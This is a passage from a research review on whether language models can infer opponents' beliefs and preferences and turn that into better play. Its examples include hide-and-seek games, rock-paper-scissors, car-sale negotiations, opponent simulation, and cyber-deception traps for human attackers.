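Another study from the same project shows how much the missing information matters. Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, found persistence in the logs of only one of 33 participants, whereas everyone in the notes study used at least six persistence techniques. The studies may cover different people, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A defender who counted persistence techniques in these logs would score almost every attacker zero.

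### Questionnaires as a source of right answers

Kim and colleagues compared the questionnaire answers with every kind of activity a model had identified in the logs. A rise of one standard deviation in risk propensity was associated with about three times as much activity aimed at getting into systems and about three times as much data collection. This fits the idea that people who like risk act more boldly.

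The statistics are weaker than they look, however. The variance of the counts was 3.64 times what the method assumes. This makes the margins of error too small and the tests less cautious, although Kim and colleagues say the opposite. A rough correction multiplies the margins by the square root of 3.64, or about 1.9. None of the twelve links they report between a questionnaire and a kind of activity then passes the 5% threshold. The overall test for risk propensity also fails, but the tests for reflective thinking and resistance to gain framing still pass.

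Psychologists often measure loss aversion by asking people to choose between lotteries, as *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security* (2025) explains. A questionnaire with such choices would match loss aversion more closely than one with a general question about enjoying risk. Behaviour in an attack is more realistic, but *The Hacker is Vulnerable Too* cautions that nobody has yet shown that such behaviour measures loss aversion.

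The clearest check of behaviour against a questionnaire is a 2026 study of a different bias, the tendency to ignore how rare something is. In *Exploiting Base Rate Neglect to Disrupt and Distract Cyber Attackers*, Bhat, Gutzwiller and colleagues placed very old software on an up-to-date server, where an attacker should have found it suspicious. They measured the behaviour of 33 experts, including how widely each one explored that server, and found no significant correlation between these measures and a standard questionnaire on the bias.

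The questionnaire had only four questions and most participants did well on it, so it may have been too easy to reveal differences between them. The behaviour may also have reflected curiosity or thoroughness instead of the bias. Bhat and colleagues couldn't tell which measure was flawed, and a study that used a language model to interpret the same behaviour would have the same problem.

The trap still worked on the group as a whole. When the server also held files that resembled the target, the median number of interactions with the server rose from 40 to 104, though some of that increase may have come from there being more interesting files to look at. For this bias, the results don't support the claim by Charles River Analytics, which led the project, that each of its studies could "effectively discern people who are susceptible" to biases. Bhat and colleagues conclude that such traps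 can be useful even when a defender doesn't know which attackers are susceptible.

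## Does reading an opponent correctly improve prediction and play?

A trap can slow attackers down even if the defender can't tell which of them are susceptible to it. The opposite also happens: a player can read an opponent correctly and gain nothing. Following Xie and colleagues, who treat play as a chain, four steps lie between the record of a game and its result:

1. The player infers the opponent's state, such as what it believes or wants.
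2. It predicts the opponent's next action.
3. It chooses the best reply to that prediction.
4. It earns a payoff, which also depends on what the opponent actually does.

### Winning with a bad forecast

In the hide-and-seek game of Xie and colleagues, the seeker gains a point for matching the hider's action and loses one otherwise. Suppose the hider will go left with probability 0.55 and right with probability 0.45.

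| Seeker's forecast of "left" | Squared error | Seeker's reply | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.16 | Left | +0.10 |
| 0.55 | 0 | Left | +0.10 |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | Right | −0.10 |

The payoff depends only on which side of 0.5 the forecast falls, because every forecast above 0.5 leads to the same reply. The first forecast is badly wrong but earns as much as the perfect one, while the last loses even though it is much closer to the truth.

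Wargame decisions can work the same way with a different threshold. If blue's reserves would either save 40 points at the hill when red attacks or earn a certain 10 points elsewhere, blue should keep them at the hill whenever it thinks an attack is more than 25% likely, so forecasts of 30% and 90% lead to the same order.

A player may not need to forecast its opponent's choices. Qwen2.5-72B earned 48 of a possible 50 points per match, in one of the two roles, against a program that repeats its last choice after a win and switches after a loss. The same model lost an average of 13 points per match as seeker and 16 as hider against a program that models how its opponent learns.

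### Supplying the opponent's beliefs

Three of the six main opponents in the study follow simple habits or repeat actions that have worked well. The other three form beliefs about the other player. The simplest learns how often that player chooses each action, and the other two allow for that player learning too. Xie and colleagues could see what each of these programs expected the model to do and how likely the program was to choose each action, so they could score the steps separately.

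In one experiment, GPT-5.4 made 54 decisions taken from six recorded matches. One version of the prompt included GPT-5.4's estimate of what the opponent expected it to do. Another included the opponent's actual expectation.

| | With its own estimate | With the true belief |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error of its forecasts | 0.043 | 0.015 |
| Decisions that matched the best action | 36 of 54 (66.7%) | 52 of 54 (96.3%) |

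The true belief saved GPT-5.4 about 0.19 points per decision. A third version of the prompt contained a belief from a different match, and the true belief beat that by about 0.30 points. The content of the belief therefore mattered, and not just the presence of a number in the prompt. (The 96.3% is not a win rate. The matches were already over, so GPT-5.4's choices couldn't affect what the opponent did next.)

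Supplying the hider's belief makes the remaining steps easy. If the hider is fairly sure the seeker will go left, the hider will probably go right, so the seeker should go right too. The experiment shows that GPT-5.4 could use a correct belief, but not that it could infer one.

In a separate test on 24 matches, GPT-5.4 estimated the opponent's beliefs from the history alone. Its average squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.013 for always answering 0.5. The constant guess did well because the programs' beliefs were typically only about 0.11 away from 0.5. GPT-5.4's estimates were typically off by about 0.16, though they may still have been on the correct side of 0.5 much of the time. Asking it to state the opponent's belief before predicting the action didn't clearly improve its predictions.

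Other results from the study suggest that GPT-5.4's main weakness was the first step, working out the opponent's state from its play. When GPT-5.4 had the program's exact rules, it calculated the action probabilities almost perfectly on 52 of 54 decisions, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle. In another small test, it always chose the best reply to its own forecast. The histories also contained usable evidence, since a predictor trained on other matches forecast the opponent's actions with an error of 0.019, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4. However, that predictor had the advantage of practice on the task.

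### Training a smaller model

Xie and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, in several ways. They first trained it to choose the best reply to the opponent's moves in recorded rounds. Before training, it lost an average of 13.5 points per match as seeker and 14.4 as hider against the most sophisticated program in its training. After this training, it gained 2.3 points as seeker and lost 1.2 as hider. Against GPT-5.4, which it had not faced in training, it gained 1.9 points as seeker but lost 14.7 as hider.

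A second version, which also learned to name the opponent's strategy and next move, played better against the same program too, but its forecasts improved less. On six matches, their squared error fell from 0.168 to 0.131, still higher than the 0.052 error of a constant guess. Its estimates of the opponent's beliefs were also worse than a constant guess.

Training directly on the opponent's action probabilities worked better, but the gain depended largely on the prompt giving the program's type and settings. With those details, the error fell from 0.081 to 0.010, well below the constant guess's 0.059. On a fresh set of matches, leaving them out raised the trained model's error from 0.012 to 0.052. When the model was trained further with the details missing from half the examples, its error on prompts without them was about a third lower than when further training always included them. This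 improvement didn't extend to the simplest of the three belief-forming programs, and against the most complex one the model was still not clearly better than a constant guess.

The third step can also fail in a model this small. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B's stated best reply fitted its own prediction in only 394 of 1,000 decisions as seeker, but in 959 of 1,000 as hider. A later version was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Its forecasts, replies and actions agreed with each other more than 99% of the time, but the forecasts were still worse than a constant guess.

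These results all come from one game with two actions, in which simple habits and real inference can produce the same moves. The forecasting tests used recorded matches, and nobody has yet checked whether a player using the better forecasts would earn more in live play. Most of the training results come from a single run, and some tests used only six matches.

The study is also about beliefs and strategies. None of its opponents was designed to be cautious or bold, and the game has no safe option, so the results don't directly show whether models can infer risk preferences.

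### People and models in the same games

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable picture of GPT-5. In its first game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does better by working if the employer inspects and by shirking otherwise. The employer is a program that learns from the employee's choices and accounts for how its own choices change what the employee expects.

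Over 150 rounds, people earned an average of 0.545 on a scale from 0 to 1 and GPT-5 earned 0.533, a difference that could be due to chance. The payoff formula implies that an employee who flipped a coin would earn 0.5 against any employer, so neither did much better than that.

Three other models did far worse until the researchers asked them to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

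| Model | Payoff without predicting first | Payoff when predicting first | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.56 | Better than chance |
| DeepSeek | 0.36 | 0.50 | About chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.28 | 0.45 | Worse than chance |

DeepSeek and Gemini earned more even though their predictions were no better than guesses. DeepSeek probably earned more because it became harder to predict. When it only had to choose, it shirked in nearly 99% of rounds, which the employer could easily exploit, but when it predicted first, it switched between working and shirking in 39% of rounds.

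The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead about the other player. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. Its scores rose slightly as the programs became more sophisticated, while people's fell. But the conditions favoured GPT-5, because its prompt listed the last ten rounds and it had no time limit. People had to remember past rounds and choose within three seconds.

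Sohail and colleagues estimated GPT-5's beliefs, which it never stated, by fitting a mathematical model of strategic reasoning to its choices and calculating what a player following that model would have believed about the opponent. By this measure, GPT-5 identified how many steps ahead the opponent was reasoning more accurately than people did. But within each group, players who adapted correctly more often scored only slightly better, if at all, and no correlation was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. GPT-5's runs were probably too similar to show much of a relationship.

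The two studies measure different things, so their results don't conflict. GPT-5 chose as if it knew which of three levels its opponent was on, whereas GPT-5.4 failed to state an accurate probability for what its opponent expected. A model could do both, since a rough idea of the opponent is often enough to find a good reply. The games and models also differed. Asking GPT-5 for its beliefs during rock-paper-scissors would show whether its stated beliefs match those inferred from its choices.

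### Knowing what the other side wants

Experimenters can tell a model what the other side wants instead of making it infer this. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* did so with two copies of Qwen3-235B that negotiated the sale of a car. They bargained over ten terms, including price, delivery, warranty and colour, and each side had private priorities. An informed negotiator received a list that sorted the other side's wishes into critical, important and flexible, along with advice on how to exploit it.

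Each row of the table covers 100 negotiations. A negotiator scores 0 for a deal worth the same to it as walking away, and 1 for its ideal deal.

| Who knew the other side's wishes | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller was informed, the buyer did better and the seller did slightly worse. The buyer's gain is too large to be chance, but the seller's loss might be chance. The scores appear to cover only completed deals. If failed negotiations count as zero, the seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31 and the buyer's hardly changes (0.57 to 0.56), so the seller's knowledge helped neither side.

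The researchers then had a language model read each negotiator's written reasoning turn by turn and extract statements about what the other side wanted. Halfway through the negotiation, more than 70% of the informed buyers' statements were right. Informed sellers were slower to mention what they knew. The informed negotiators had the answers in their prompts, so their accuracy shows that they took in the list, not that they could have inferred it. Uninformed negotiators also did better than chance, which is some evidence of real inference.

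The next measure compared these beliefs with the offers:

alignment = *d* · (*v* − 0.5),

where *d* is +1 if the negotiator thinks the other side wants more of something and −1 if it wants less, and *v* is the offer on a scale from 0 to 1. A seller who believes the buyer wants a low price and offers one at 0.3 scores −1 · (0.3 − 0.5) = +0.2. Sellers' scores were positive on average and buyers' were negative. In other words, sellers used their beliefs to please the buyer, while buyers withheld what they thought the seller wanted.

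Making a concession can be good bargaining if it brings something in return. The researchers therefore checked whether offers that moved towards the other side's wishes also improved the terms that mattered most to the negotiator making them. On average, these offers usually brought that negotiator no gain or a small loss, and the informed side tended to get the least in return.

This measure would miss a skilled negotiator who gives way and collects something in return a few turns later, but the final deals suggest that sellers didn't do this. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. When sellers gave way on the model or interior, the final price was within $1,000 of the price in deals where the buyer gave way. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone proposed than on how much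 either side cared about price.

When negotiators had to pair every concession with a demand, the share of failed negotiations among informed pairs rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. With DeepSeek-R1, informing only the seller again helped the buyer, by 0.070. But R1's buyers were more accommodating than Qwen's, so the buyers' tendency to hold back may be specific to Qwen.

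The instructions may have contributed to the result by making sellers too willing to give way. They told both sides that reaching agreement was important and that they should seriously consider reasonable offers. That willingness might be less of a drawback in a mediator. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) studies a model in this neutral role, where it infers and applies the interests of both sides.

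### When an opponent model helps

Models can benefit more from what they know about an opponent if a program makes them use that knowledge to test possible replies. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried this in repeated negotiations over a single price. In a first test without the method, two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiated 20 times with access to the history. They mostly did no better in the last five rounds than in the first five.

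The method adds a second model that reads the earlier negotiations and imitates the opponent. The negotiator writes five candidate messages, and the two models play out the rest of the negotiation from each one. The negotiator then sends the message that led to the best simulated result.

The table shows how much this improved on the same model's ordinary play against Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also gives results for a simpler method, in which a model picks the best of several candidates without simulating the opponent's replies. Liu and colleagues don't state the units, but they are probably percentages of the amount at stake.

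| Negotiator | Picking without simulation | Picking with simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, buyer | +0.7 | +3.0 |
| Qwen3, buyer | +4.1 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3.3, buyer | −1.8 | +4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, seller | +2.1 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3, seller | +18.1 | +18.5 |
| Llama 3.3, seller | +10.6 | +14.7 |

Simulating the opponent clearly helped the buyers. For the sellers, most of the gain came from comparing several messages, and with Qwen3 the simulation added almost nothing. In a second game, a resource exchange, Llama did better without the simulation when it moved second. In the price negotiations, simulation helped much less when the candidate messages were independent samples instead of deliberately different strategies, since even a good opponent model is of little use when the replies it compares are much the same. Llama's sellers, for instance, went from a gain of 14.7 to a loss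 of 1.3.

The simulated opponent didn't have to be completely realistic. It was instructed to assume the best outcome for the negotiator whenever it was unsure how the real opponent would respond. This encourages the negotiator to try ambitious offers.

Liu and colleagues also derived a limit on how much an inaccurate opponent model can cost. Let εₜ be the largest possible error in the model's probabilities on the opponent's turn t. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, a player who replies perfectly to the model instead of the real opponent loses at most

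2 · (ε₁ + ε₂ + …).

The published version omits the factor of 2, but it is needed. Suppose an opponent accepts one offer 60% of the time and an equally valuable one 40% of the time, while the model predicts 50% for both. Each prediction is off by 0.1, but a player who picks the wrong offer loses, on average, 0.2 of the offer's value. The formula gives only the worst-case loss, and as hide-and-seek shows, a large error may not reduce the player's payoff at all.

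The structured opponent models of Cao and colleagues improved play in the number-guessing game and also in an auction game, where players bid for the water they needed to survive. Players using the structured method lasted 7.8 rounds on average, compared with 7.1 for those using the best rival method, which had GPT-4o reason about what the other players expected.

As Cao and colleagues added each component, forecasts and play again did not consistently improve together. All these figures come from games against a version of GPT-4o that reasoned step by step.

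| Version of GPT-4o | Average prediction error | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| No opponent model | 43.0% | 4% |
| Direct links from observations to actions | 30.4% | 19% |
| Added explanations of the opponent's choices | 27.1% | 51% |
| Full method | 25.3% | 61% |

The direct links reduced the prediction error most, but the added explanations raised the win rate most. This may be partly because only the closest guess wins, so a small improvement near the right number can matter more than a large one far from it. The explanations may also have helped GPT-4o choose its own number, apart from improving its forecasts.

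The strongest evidence that the opponent model itself was useful is that weaker models did better when given it. Llama 3 8B won 7% of games when it reasoned step by step and 31% when it used the opponent model that GPT-4o had built. Its prediction error fell from 76.1% to 45.8%. Llama 3 8B also received worked examples of GPT-4o's reasoning, so some of the gain may have come from those.

### Which step fails?

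Whether a correct reading helps depends largely on how hard it is to find a good reply. Hide-and-seek has only two possible replies, and GPT-5.4 reliably chose the right one once it knew what the opponent believed, but it was weak at inferring that belief. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B also had trouble choosing replies that fit its own predictions.

In the car negotiation, the prompt supplied the other side's wishes, but an offer could combine ten terms in many ways, and the negotiators failed at the third step. In the simpler price negotiations, comparing simulated outcomes often improved that step. These differences may also explain why knowing opponents' true types improved play in *EpiAgent*'s small games, while changing the risk ratings had little clear effect on most models in *TriEx*'s poker games.

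The prediction questions in the wargame benchmark also supply information about the opponent, yet the models scored only 21.9 to 35.2 when that information concerned risk. These low scores do not necessarily show a failure at the second step, because "risk-averse" is a much weaker clue than the beliefs that GPT-5.4 received. If a hider expects the seeker to go left, the hider's own choice is nearly certain, whereas a cautious commander might wait, retreat or call for artillery. To predict which, a model also has to understand the position on the board.
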